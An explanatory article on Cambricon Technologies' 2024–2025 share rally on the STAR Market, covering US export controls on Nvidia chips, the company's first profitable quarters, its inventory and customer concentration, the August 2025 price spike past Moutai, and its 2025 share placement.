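# Cambricon's 2024–2025 share rally on the Shanghai STAR Market

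## Cambricon, the STAR Market and the US limits on Nvidia's sales

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs AI accelerators, the chips data centres use to train and run AI models. It sells almost entirely inside China, where US export rules have limited sales by its main foreign competitor, Nvidia, since 2022. Its shares trade on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Their price rose about tenfold between the end of 2023 and late August 2025, and a Cambricon share briefly cost more than a share of the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. The rise began while the company was still losing money, and investors have argued ever since about how much of it is justified by the business.

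### The company

Chen Tianshi, a computer scientist, set up Cambricon on 15 March 2016 with Beijing Zhongke Suanyuan, an asset-management company of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cambricon's registered capital was 900,000 yuan, according to *财务报表附注* (2025), the notes to its audited accounts for 2024. Chen and his older brother and co-founder, Chen Yunji, had both been researchers at the Academy, as Smith (2025) recounts in *'The Nvidia of China' says revenue spiked 14X last quarter*. Chen Yunji later returned to academic work.

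Cambricon is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. Its main products are accelerators for cloud servers and the boards that carry them. It also sells complete machines, smaller chips for devices outside the data centre, licences to its processor designs, and accompanying software. Cambricon records a hardware sale when the customer signs for the goods or accepts them, so a single large delivery can change a quarter's revenue substantially.

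Before 2019 nearly all of Cambricon's revenue came from Huawei, which licensed Cambricon's processor designs for its expensive phones and then switched to its own designs. Caixin's *Cambricon Tops China's Market* (2025) puts the income from Huawei in the first half of 2020 at 5.5 million yuan, less than a fifth of the year before. Cambricon turned to government contracts and state-backed computing projects instead. When it went public on 20 July 2020, it had lost its largest customer and had been losing money for three years. It had no profitable quarter until late 2024.

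### STAR Market rules and the price-earnings ratio

Shanghai's main board requires three years of profits, so it would not have admitted a company like Cambricon. The STAR Market opened in 2019 partly to admit unprofitable firms. Its listing rules combine expected market capitalisation (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) with other tests. One of its routes requires an expected market capitalisation of at least 1.5 billion yuan, sales of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year, and research spending of at least 15% of sales over three years.

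Cambricon sold its new shares at 64.39 yuan each. The STAR Market sets no price limit for a share's first five trading days, and Cambricon's rose about 230% on the first, to a little over 210 yuan. From the sixth day, the price can move at most 20% up or down from the previous close, compared with 10% on the main board. Two days at the upper limit would raise a 100-yuan share to 144 yuan on the STAR Market and 121 yuan on the main board, which is one reason popular STAR shares can move so much in a week. By late 2022, Caixin reports, Cambricon's shares had fallen to 54 yuan, below the issue price and about a quarter of the first day's close.

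Much of the later dispute concerns the trailing price-earnings ratio, which is market capitalisation divided by net profit over the last four reported quarters. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at 50 yuan, for a market capitalisation of 5 billion yuan. In its last four quarters it lost 50 million yuan, lost 30 million, earned 40 million and earned 60 million, for a total profit of 20 million and a ratio of 250. If it earns another 60 million in each of the next two quarters, the two losses drop out of the sum, four-quarter profit rises to 220 million, and the ratio falls to about 23 at the same share price. The ratio is meaningless for a company that loses money over the four quarters. For one that has only just become profitable, it is very high and falls fast if the profits continue. Cambricon went through both stages during the rally.

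### The limits on Nvidia's sales to China

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI accelerators to China, which shut out Nvidia's best data-centre chips of the time. Nvidia brought out slower versions for Chinese customers. A second rule, effective on 17 November 2023, changed the performance thresholds. It also required licences for sales of controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, as the trade-law summary *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains.

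Nvidia then designed a still weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new thresholds. BIS measures chips by "total processing performance", which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The H20 scores about 2,400, while Nvidia's much stronger H200 scores about 15,800.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 as well, but it reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the US government was to receive 15% of the H20's China revenue in return, but that it and Nvidia had still not finalised the deal in late August. By then the obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. Its officials had raised security concerns about Nvidia's products, and in August, after the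 US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chips, the Chinese government told technology companies to stop using the H20. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for its second quarter.

Washington loosened its limits further a few months later. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had routinely refused such licences until then. It now considers applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000, subject to several conditions. For example, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before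 export. The United States also charges a 25% tariff on the chips as they pass through the country.

Few of the chips reached their buyers. Beijing allowed the first deliveries only in August 2026, under import licences granted case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each company's US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received some 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping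 them.

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) had told exporters in guidance of 31 May that firms headquartered in China need licences wherever they are, but this covered chips shipped for those firms, not chips they rented from a foreign operator. An interim final rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 750 H200s, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which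 Lutnick considers likely places for diversion, and gives companies with sales under way 90 days to obtain licences. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

As of early December 2026, there is a legal route for the H200 into China, but Beijing lets few of the chips through and Nvidia has stopped using the route. Stronger chips remain barred. In 2022 Washington alone kept Nvidia out of the Chinese market, but since August 2025 much of the restriction has come from Beijing. This change matters to anyone valuing Cambricon, because a friendlier policy in Washington would not by itself bring its competitor back.

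### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

US policy has also affected Cambricon directly. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, the list of organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence. The shares fell more than 10% in a week. In *关于美国关税政策调整对公司业务影响的自愿性信息披露公告* (2025), a notice to investors about the American tariffs of that April, Cambricon acknowledged that the listing restricts its purchases of US products and technology. It also said that customers abroad brought in less than 1% of revenue in both 2023 and 2024. The listing therefore has little effect on Cambricon's sales, but it puts supply at risk, because a fabless company depends on design software and on factories that use American equipment.

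Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the controls defeat their own purpose, because Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Chinese designers, who then have the revenue and the incentive to improve. He estimated that the Chinese market would have been worth about $50 billion to Nvidia in 2025 if the company had been able to compete there. In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Huang had a commercial interest in this argument, but analysts without one said much the same. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research told Paoli that banning the H20 amounted to handing the market to Huawei, Cambricon and other local firms.

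The counterargument is that Cambricon benefits from customers who can't buy elsewhere only to the extent that it can supply them. The Entity List keeps it from the most advanced manufacturing, and Smith reports low yields and too little capacity. On this view, the controls on Nvidia create demand that the controls on Cambricon stop it from meeting, leaving China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, which is what supporters of the controls want.

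The figures fit the reply better in the early years. Caixin's growth rate for the first half of 2025 implies that Cambricon's revenue was about 65 million yuan (roughly $9 million) in the first half of 2024. That was well over a year after the first controls, and shutting out Nvidia's best chips had not yet begun to make Cambricon rich. However, Nvidia was still selling weaker chips in China at the time, so it was only partly shut out.

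Huang's side of the argument looks stronger in 2025. Cambricon's revenue for the first half of the year was $403 million, about 44 times that of a year earlier. But Nvidia said its sales forecast for the July quarter alone would have been $8 billion higher without the restrictions, which is about twenty times Cambricon's revenue for those six months. Rasgon described Cambricon's growth as going from "tiny to small". The controls opened a market for Chinese designers that was far larger than Cambricon could fill. Its share will depend on manufacturing and on competition from Huawei, which sells many more chips.

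### The share price to July 2025

Cambricon's shares rose before its revenue did. They climbed from 54 yuan in late 2022, around the time of the Entity List decision, to 270 yuan in April 2023. By the end of that year they had lost half their value, and the 2024–2025 rally started from that level.

| Date | Price in yuan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about 135 | closing price |
| 30 trading days to 26 July 2024 | about 199 or more | average implied by the first buyback ceiling |
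| Late August 2024 | about 240 | worked back from Caixin's one-year rise |
| End of 2024 | about 658 | closing price |
| 30 trading days to 23 June 2025 | about 546 or more | average implied by the second buyback ceiling |
| Start of July 2025 | about 600 | worked back from Caixin's rise since July |

These are the share prices quoted at the time. In May 2026 Cambricon issued 4.9 new shares for every 10 that investors held, so later charts show these prices divided by about 1.49.

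Two of the rows come from a small share buyback, which shows how quickly the share price exceeded what the board had planned for. On 26 July 2024 the directors approved spending between 20 and 40 million yuan on the company's own shares within twelve months, for employee share schemes, at no more than 297.77 yuan a share. Eleven months later the company had bought nothing. Cambricon's *关于调整回购公司股份价格上限的公告* (2025), the notice raising the limit to 818.87 yuan, explains that the market price had gone above the old one. That accounts for only part of the delay, since the shares were at about 240 yuan in late August 2024, well below the old limit, and the company had still not bought any.

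The new ceiling was 2.75 times the old one. According to the notice, it does not exceed 150% of the average price over the previous 30 trading days, so that average was at least 546 yuan. (The 2024 average in the table assumes that the directors kept to the same limit then.) The ceiling is therefore not evidence of what the board thought a share was worth. The buyback was also tiny. At 818.87 yuan a share, the full 40 million yuan would have bought fewer than 49,000 of the more than 417 million shares.

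The timing of the rally is also hard to explain by export controls alone. Nearly all of the rise up to July 2025 came in the last four months of 2024, when the price went from about 240 to 658 yuan and the company reached its first quarterly profit. The H20 ban of April 2025 removed the best chip that Nvidia could still sell in China, which should have helped Cambricon, yet its shares were lower at the start of July than at New Year. The second climb began that month, just as the US government was allowing H20 sales to resume, and by late August the price had more than doubled.

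## The first profitable quarters, late 2024 to the end of 2025

Cambricon made its first quarterly profit in the last quarter of 2024, when most of the early rise in its shares also took place. Investors who bought then could not yet see that result. The latest accounts they had covered July to September, when Cambricon took in 121 million yuan and lost 194 million. Those accounts also showed that inventory had risen from about 240 million yuan to 1.02 billion in three months, according to *2024年报&25Q1季报点评*, a note by Chen and Li (2025), analysts at the broker Soochow Securities. The increase suggested that Cambricon was stocking up for much larger sales.

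### Results by quarter

Chinese listed companies don't publish a separate fourth-quarter report, so investors calculate that quarter's result by subtracting the nine-month figure from the full-year figure. Cambricon lost 724 million yuan in the first nine months of 2024 but 452 million over the full year, so it made a profit of 272 million in the fourth quarter. The quarterly breakdown in its 2024 annual report, *2024年年度报告* (2025), has the same figure. The 2025 quarters in the table below come from its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告*. All amounts in the table are in millions of yuan, and the last column is the total net profit for the latest four quarters.

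| Quarter | Revenue | Net profit | Net profit without one-off items | Operating cash flow | Net profit, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 989 | 272 | −2.5 | 192 | −452 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,111 | 355 | 276 | −1,399 | 130 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,769 | 683 | 637 | 2,311 | 1,116 |
| Q3 2025 | 1,727 | 567 | 506 | −940 | 1,877 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,890 | 455 | 351 | −469 | 2,059 |

The last column shows the profit used to calculate the trailing price-earnings ratio. It turned positive with the first-quarter 2025 report and was more than eight times as large one quarter later. If the share price had not changed, the ratio would have fallen by almost 90% between those two reports.

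In 2025 Cambricon had revenue of 6.50 billion yuan and a net profit of 2.06 billion, its first annual profit since listing. The company announced the result on 28 February 2026 in a notice of preliminary figures, *2025年度业绩快报公告* (2026), and attributed the profit to revenue growth. The audited profit was the same, and offset less than half of the 4.67 billion yuan of losses the group had accumulated by the end of 2024.

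### The 4,348% increase

In the summary of its half-year report (*2025年半年度报告摘要*), Cambricon reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up 4,348% from a year earlier. It made a net profit of 1.04 billion yuan, compared with a loss of 530 million yuan in the same period of 2024.

The percentage is correct, but it is so high largely because revenue in the first half of 2024 was only 65 million yuan, which was low even for Cambricon. Liang and Hsiao report in *China's top AI chip unicorn faces revenue slump amidst AI boom* that it was 43% less than a year before, which implies about 114 million yuan in the first half of 2023. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was up about 160% from the 1.11 billion yuan of the previous six months, which is a better measure of how quickly the business was growing at the time.

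Revenue rose 4,230% year-on-year in the first quarter of 2025, 4,425% in the second, 1,333% in the third and 91% in the fourth. The fourth quarter had the highest revenue of the year, but its growth rate was lower because revenue had already been much higher in the fourth quarter of 2024 than earlier that year. Full-year revenue rose 453% in 2025.

Cambricon sold about 117,000 chips and boards in 2025, three times as many as in 2024, while its revenue rose to five and a half times the 2024 level. Revenue per unit therefore rose from roughly 30,000 to 55,000 yuan. This average is crude because it combines cheap chips for small devices with expensive data-centre boards, and a change in the mix could account for much of the rise.

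### Why profit fell after the second quarter

Quarterly net profit peaked at 683 million yuan in the second quarter of 2025 and was a third lower by the fourth. Revenue did not fall over the same period, but net profit dropped from 39% of revenue to 24%, so higher costs must explain the decline.

Cambricon's profit without one-off items fell from about 637 million yuan in the second quarter to an average of 429 million in the third and fourth. The company's discussion of its annual results compares whole years and doesn't address this drop of 208 million, but higher research and development spending accounts for roughly two-thirds of it. Cambricon spent about 222 million yuan on research and development in the second quarter and an average of 356 million in the next two, an increase of 134 million. That average comes from subtracting first-half spending of about 457 million, or 15.85% of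 revenue, from the full-year total of 1,169 million, which leaves about 713 million for the second half. The research staff grew from 741 people to 887 over the year.

The remainder is harder to explain. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 56.0% in the first quarter and averaged 55.0% over the other three. At this level of sales, a decline of one percentage point reduces gross profit by less than 20 million yuan a quarter, although the margin could have fallen more sharply late in the year than the average shows. Cambricon warned that material prices were rising. The research figures also exclude employee share awards, whose cost rose from 179 million yuan in 2024 to 239 million in 2025.

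A fall in profit caused by research spending is not very alarming in a chip designer, which has to keep bringing out new products. The flat revenue is more worrying for anyone who bought the shares for growth. Fourth-quarter revenue was only 7% higher than in the second quarter. Either limited manufacturing capacity or a pause in orders could explain the plateau, and the accounts don't show which.

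### Subsidies and other one-off items

Chinese companies also report net profit without items that the securities regulator classes as non-recurring, such as most government grants and gains on financial investments. By this measure, Cambricon's first profitable quarter was the first quarter of 2025 rather than the fourth quarter of 2024. Non-recurring items added 275 million yuan to the fourth-quarter result, and without them the company lost 2.5 million yuan. In the first quarter of 2025, 276 million of its 355 million yuan net profit was recurring, according to its report for that quarter, *2025年第一季度报告* (2025).

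| Million yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | −452 | 2,059 |
| Government grants classed as one-off | 217 | 263 |
| Reversed provisions for doubtful debts | 159 | 10 |
| Gains on financial assets | 35 | 29 |
| All one-off items, net | 413 | 289 |
| Net profit without one-off items | −865 | 1,770 |

The provisions in the third row are sums that Cambricon had earlier deducted from profit because it doubted that certain customers would pay. It added them back when payment looked more likely, which reduced the 2024 loss by 159 million yuan without any new sales. All one-off items together nearly halved that year's loss. In 2025 they made up 14% of net profit, so Cambricon would have made an annual profit without them, although their share was 23% in the weak fourth quarter.

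The recurring figure may be a little too strict in treating grants as one-off, since Cambricon recorded 270 million yuan of them in 2022, 141 million in 2023 and more in each of the next two years. However, the grants it had received but not yet counted as income shrank from 467 million to 259 million yuan during 2025, leaving less to add to later profits unless new grants arrive.

Cambricon's low tax bill raised its 2025 net profit by about as much as the one-off items did, and the recurring profit figure doesn't adjust for it. Profit before tax was only about 0.2 million yuan higher than net profit, so the company paid almost no income tax, presumably because it could set earlier losses against its profits. At the 15% rate China grants to qualifying technology companies, net profit would have been about 1.75 billion yuan.

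### One product line and a few customers

Nearly all of this revenue comes from chips, boards and servers for data centres, which Cambricon calls its cloud line. The line accounted for 99.3% of revenue in 2024 and 99.7% in 2025 (6.48 billion of the 6.50 billion yuan).

Cambricon's dependence on its cloud line is recent. Total revenue rose by 66% in 2024, but the growth rates in the 2024 report imply that the cloud line brought in only about 91 million of the company's 709 million yuan in revenue in 2023. About 600 million yuan of the rest apparently came from complete computing clusters, the only other sizable business the company describes. The cluster revenue disappeared in 2024, while cloud sales rose almost thirteenfold. The cloud business has lower margins, and the gross margin fell from 69% in 2023 to 57% in 2024.

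The exchange also changed who was buying. The table shows the share of revenue from the largest customers.

| Year | Largest customer | Five largest together |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 84.9% |
| 2023 | – | 92.4% |
| 2024 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| 2025 | 26.2% | 88.7% |

In 2024 Cambricon made most of its sales to one company, which it describes as a long-standing partner and which bought 930 million yuan of chips. The top five customers' share of sales barely changed in 2025, but sales were spread far more evenly among them, so losing any one would hurt Cambricon but not threaten its survival. The largest customer bought 1.70 billion yuan of chips, the second 1.40 billion, the third 1.24 billion, and the other two 764 million and 655 million.

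Four of these five customers were new in 2025, and together they provided about 70% of the year's revenue. This is good evidence that demand had spread beyond one buyer, at a time when Chinese companies were looking for substitutes for Nvidia's chips. But it also means that most of the revenue came from companies with no record of repeat orders. The third-largest customer, like the one that dominated 2024, is a long-standing partner, and the two may be the same company. If so, it increased its purchases by about a third. If not, the dominant customer of 2024 cut its purchases to below 655 million yuan.

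Press reports have named ByteDance and Alibaba as large buyers. The filings do not confirm this, because Cambricon ranks its five largest customers without naming them. *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2025), the prospectus for Cambricon's share sale, describes its main customers only by type: server makers, companies with AI applications, local governments that want computing centres, and internet companies. If an internet company buys servers with Cambricon chips from a manufacturer, the manufacturer is the customer in Cambricon's accounts. A press report could therefore be right about who uses the chips and still not identify any of the five largest customers.

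Cambricon's largest supplier, also unnamed, accounted for 22% of its purchases in 2024 and 55% in 2025, while its sales became less concentrated. For a company on the Entity List, depending on one supplier this much is at least as serious as its dependence on its customers.

### Inventory and cash

Cambricon made a profit of 2.06 billion yuan in 2025, but its operations used 498 million yuan more cash than they brought in, down from 1.62 billion yuan in 2024. Most of the gap between profit and cash in 2025 came from inventory. When a company buys materials for chips, it spends the cash immediately, but the cost reduces profit only when it sells the finished product. Cambricon's inventory rose from 99 million yuan at the end of 2023 to 1.77 billion at the end of 2024 and 4.94 billion at the end of 2025, when it made up 37% of total assets.

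Operating cash flow was very uneven in 2025. Operations used 1.40 billion yuan in the first quarter, which Cambricon attributed to higher purchases, and cash at the bank fell from 1.99 billion to 652 million. Operations generated 2.31 billion in the second quarter, but the outflows resumed in the third. The board still proposed a dividend of 632 million yuan for 2025, which the company could afford because investors had paid 3.99 billion yuan for new shares in October.

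There is little sign that Cambricon inflated its sales by delivering to customers who had yet to pay. Customers owed the company 671 million yuan at the end of 2025, about a third of one quarter's revenue. The doubt is about its unsold inventory.

Chen and Li, who recommended buying the shares, saw Cambricon's inventory as future revenue. It was worth 2.76 billion yuan at the end of March 2025. At a gross margin of 56%, cost is 44% of the price, so selling goods that cost this much would bring in about 6.27 billion yuan. On this basis, Chen and Li raised their forecast of the 2025 profit from 210 million yuan to 1.31 billion. Cambricon sold 5.39 billion yuan worth of goods in the next three quarters and made a larger profit than they forecast.

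The same calculation for the end of 2025, using that year's margin of 55%, gives about 11 billion yuan of future revenue. This estimate holds only if customers want the chips at similar prices when they are ready. Not all of the inventory corresponds to orders, because Cambricon buys partly on its own demand forecasts and planned to build up inventory to protect against rising material prices. Customers had paid only 0.6 million yuan in advance at the end of the year. The company warned that it might have to write down part of the inventory if the market changed, which would reduce profit.

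## Passing Moutai, the risk warning and the share sale, August to October 2025

Cambricon published its half-year report late on Tuesday 26 August 2025, and the next day its share price briefly passed Kweichow Moutai's. The price had almost doubled in the four weeks before the report. Two days after the report, the company warned investors that the price might no longer reflect the business. In September it sold new shares at almost ten times the price of its previous sale.

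### The climb past Moutai

Cambricon's shares closed at about 679 yuan on 28 July. They passed 1,000 yuan in the week of 18 August and gained another 11.4% on Monday 25 August, according to Bright Star (2025), in *Tech sector's growth reflected in A-shares' latest '1,000-yuan stock'*. Moutai closed at 1,490 yuan that day, about 100 yuan above Cambricon.

On 27 August Cambricon's share price rose above Moutai's during trading, to about 1,465 yuan, but fell back before the close. It first closed above Moutai's on 28 August, at 1,587.91 yuan. Yicai (2025) reported a high of 1,595.88 yuan that day, a record at the time.

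| Date (2025) | Closing price in yuan | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | about 679 | – |
| 25 August | 1,384.93 | +11.4% |
| 26 August | about 1,329 | −4.0% |
| 27 August | 1,372.10 | +3.2% |
| 28 August | 1,587.91 | +15.7% |
| 29 August | 1,492.49 | −6.0% |
| 3 September | about 1,405 | – |
| 4 September | 1,202 | −14.5% |
| 10 September | 1,273 | +3.7% |

Fortune (2025) correctly called Cambricon China's most expensive stock, meaning that one share cost more than a share of any other mainland company. Several reports, including *AI chipmaker Cambricon briefly overtakes Moutai as China's most valuable stock* (Caixin and Jiang, 2025), wrongly called it the "most valuable". With about 418 million shares, Cambricon had a market capitalisation of 664 billion yuan at the close on 28 August. Moutai, with about 1.25 billion shares, was worth about 1.84 trillion yuan at its early September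 price, nearly three times as much. A Cambricon share would have had to cost about 4,400 yuan for the company to match Moutai's market capitalisation.

A company's share price depends on how many shares it has issued. If Cambricon had made its May 2026 bonus issue a year earlier, its share price on 28 August would have been about 1,066 yuan at the same market capitalisation, and it would not have passed Moutai's.

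### Reported causes of the rise

Most reports linked the rise to the half-year results, which showed Cambricon's first profitable first half. The results probably explain much of the gains on 27 and 28 August, but about 70% of the month's rise came before the company published them. Investors may have expected good figures because the first quarter had been profitable.

Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, mention another cause. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had said that its latest model update was tailored to the next generation of Chinese chips. It was referring to a format that stores numbers in 8 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and speed up calculation, but a chip has to support the format to get the full benefit. DeepSeek didn't name a chipmaker. Cambricon was an obvious candidate for investors because it was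 one of the largest listed designers of AI accelerators, and Huawei is not listed. In July, answering questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Cambricon said it had planned to add support for 8-bit formats of this kind in an earlier project.

Goldman Sachs had also raised its twelve-month price target by 50%, to 1,835 yuan, Xu reported in *Cambricon’s Shares Tumble After Chinese AI Chip Firm Flags Risks*. On 26 August, the day of the results, the Chinese cabinet issued guidelines for spreading AI across the economy, which investors expected to increase demand for Chinese chips.

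Chinese shares were rising in general, but much less than Cambricon's. The CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, gained 10% in a month, according to Malaya's *Shares of Chinese AI chipmaker Cambricon tumble on profit-booking* (2025). The STAR 50, an index of 50 large STAR Market companies, was up 26% for the year in early September, partly because of Cambricon. Cambricon had risen 134% and made up 15% of the index, so it had added at least eight percentage points by itself.

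### The warning of 29 August

Cambricon issued its risk warning after the close on 28 August and dated it the following day. The company said its share price had risen 133.86% since 28 July, more than most other shares in its industry and far more than the main indices. It therefore warned that the price could become detached from the company's fundamentals and that buyers could face large losses.

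The company also responded to forecasts circulating in the market by issuing its own. It expected 2025 revenue of 5 to 7 billion yuan, four to six times the 2024 figure, but stressed that this was a preliminary estimate and not a commitment. Revenue in the first half had already reached 2.88 billion yuan, and two more quarters at the second quarter's level would have brought the year's total to about 6.4 billion. Most of the forecast range therefore implied flat or falling quarterly sales. Revenue for the year came to 6.50 billion yuan, within the range, and sales in the last two quarters were close to the second quarter's level.

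Cambricon denied that it was planning to release a new product and called online reports about one false and misleading. This gave investors who had bought the shares after DeepSeek's statement, hoping for a new Cambricon chip soon, reason to reconsider. Cambricon also repeated in the warning that the Entity List threatened its supplies, including design licences, servers, manufacturing and packaging.

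The most widely quoted figure was the trailing price-earnings ratio of 5,117.75, compared with 88.97 for the industry. It was a poor guide to the company's earnings at the time because it did not yet include the second-quarter profit. The comparison group was also strange for a chip designer, because the official classification puts Cambricon in software and information technology services. The warning also gave the ratio of market capitalisation to net assets (what a company owns minus what it owes), which does not depend on profit. Cambricon's ratio was 113.98, compared with 5.95 for the industry.

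The company said that it knew of no undisclosed matter that could move the price and that its directors, executives and controlling shareholder had not been trading the shares.

### The falls and the STAR 50 cap

Cambricon's shares fell as much as 10.6% on 29 August and closed down 6%. Moutai was again the most expensive share by 3 September at the latest. On 4 September Cambricon fell 14.45% to close at 1,202 yuan, 24% below its close five trading days earlier.

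Malaya, reporting on the morning of 4 September, attributed the drop to profit-taking and a media report that Chinese officials were considering measures to cool the stock market. The selling extended beyond Cambricon. Other chip shares fell nearly 6% that morning and the STAR 50 fell more than 5%. Cambricon's decline, then about 12%, accounted for only about two percentage points of the index's fall.

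Investors also worried that index funds would have to sell Cambricon shares. Funds that track the STAR 50 hold each company's shares in proportion to its weight in the index. Each company's weight is capped at 10% when the index is reset, but it moves with the share price between resets, and Cambricon's had reached about 15%. At the next reset, due on 12 September, a fund would have had to sell about a third of its Cambricon shares to return to 10%.

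Two STAR 50 funds were among Cambricon's ten largest shareholders at the end of June and together held 20 million shares. If they still held that many in early September, a third would have been about 6.7 million shares, worth 9.4 billion yuan at the price before the fall. Other investors knew the date and the cap, and had reason to sell before the funds did. But the fall reduced Cambricon's weight, and so reduced the number of shares the funds needed to sell. The price also recovered by 6% in the four trading days to 10 September, before the reset, which suggests fear of fund sales was only one of the causes.

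### The "Moutai curse"

Many Chinese investors believe that a stock soon falls after its share price passes Moutai's. KrASIA's *Cambricon briefly tops Kweichow Moutai, reviving a stock market superstition*, a translated article from the business site 36Kr, looks at 14 companies whose share prices passed Moutai's before Cambricon's did. Only two, China State Shipbuilding and the liquor maker Yanghe, held their gains for more than a year. Half began to fall within a month.

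The worst case was Baofeng, an online video company. It passed Moutai on 14 May 2015 and its shares later reached 327 yuan, but the market crashed in June. The company later lost money, its founder went to prison, and its shares were worth 0.28 yuan when the exchange delisted it. Qtone Education had a price-earnings ratio of more than 1,600 at its height and relied on acquisitions for growth. Its shares collapsed after it reported its first quarterly loss in early 2017.

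The 12 failures out of 14 are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the companies passed Moutai around 2015, at the top of a bubble, and then fell in the same crash. A fair test would compare them with shares that had risen as much without passing Moutai, which 36Kr doesn't do. Those shares probably fell too, in which case passing Moutai made no difference.

Staying ahead of Moutai is also much harder than holding on to a gain. In 2015 a share price of 327 yuan was enough to beat Moutai, but ten years later it took nearly 1,500. A stock that tripled from 327 yuan over that time would still have fallen behind.

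Shares that have risen many times over on a popular theme often fall hard when the market turns. Cambricon was such a stock in August 2025, although the wider market had risen much less than in 2015. The Shanghai Composite index was up about 21% for the year, compared with 57% in the first half of 2015.

### The plan to sell shares, and the July cut

On 30 April 2025, before the summer rally, Cambricon's board approved a plan to raise up to 4.98 billion yuan through a private placement, a sale of new shares to at most 35 selected investors. The plan limited the new shares to 5% of those already in issue. Most of the money was for two three-year research projects, one for chips and one for software.

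The Shanghai Stock Exchange sent the company questions about the plan on 16 June. It asked Cambricon to show that the amount was reasonable, given the cash it already had, and to say whether it could reuse equipment and design licences from earlier projects. On 17 July the board cut the maximum by about 20%, to 3.985 billion yuan, and the company published the cut and its answers the next day.

In its notice, Cambricon gave only its "actual circumstances" as the reason. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Cambricon Wins Approval for $559 Million Share Sale Amid Stock Frenzy* (2025) attributes the cut to concerns at the exchange. The timing makes this the most likely explanation, but neither Cambricon nor the exchange has confirmed it.

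The cut left the research projects' total budgets unchanged, and Cambricon was to pay the difference from other funds. The table shows how much placement money each item was to receive, in millions of yuan, including a later change.

| Use of the money | April 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: equipment | 21 | 21 | 781 |
| Chips: design licences and tools | 401 | 301 | 301 |
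| Chips: salaries | 1,540 | 1,540 | 630 |
| Chips: prototypes and testing | 725 | 185 | 335 |
| Chips: initial working capital | 205 | 0 | 0 |
| Software: equipment | 213 | 187 | 587 |
| Software: salaries | 1,383 | 1,261 | 861 |
| Other project costs | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| General working capital | 480 | 479 | 447 |
| Total | 4,980 | 3,985 | 3,953 |

More than half of the July 2025 reduction came from prototypes and testing, which include the expensive first production runs of a new chip. The total in the last column is lower because it leaves out 32 million yuan of issue costs.

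To justify the reduced amount, Cambricon calculated that it would be 6.17 billion yuan short over the three years to 2027. It had 1.81 billion yuan available at the end of 2024. It expected to need 4.5 billion for the two projects and about 2 billion as a cash reserve, and assumed operations would use another 1.47 billion.

The calculation assumed that revenue would grow by 27% a year, the average rate from 2022 to 2024, which gave 1.49 billion yuan for 2025. By the time Cambricon sent it to the exchange, the first half of the year was over, and revenue for those six months was almost twice that figure. The company stated that the figure was an assumption, not a forecast, and six weeks later, in its risk warning, it put revenue for the year at 5 to 7 billion yuan. Despite the higher sales, operations used 498 million yuan of cash in 2025, compared with 346 million in the calculation, because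 the company was building up so much inventory.

### The auction in September

The exchange approved the sale on 15 August and the China Securities Regulatory Commission on 5 September. Cambricon announced the second approval on 10 September, and its shares rose 3.7% that day (Huang, 2025, *Cambricon’s Stock Gains After Chinese AI Chip Leader Gets Nod*).

The rules set a minimum price of 80% of the average over the previous 20 trading days. That average was about 1,352 yuan, so the minimum was 1,081.32 yuan. Cambricon and its underwriter, CITIC Securities, invited 159 investors to bid on the morning of 22 September, and 26 did. Each could submit up to three prices and the amount it would buy at each. At their lowest prices, the bidders together wanted about 9.8 billion yuan worth of shares, almost two and a half times the amount on offer.

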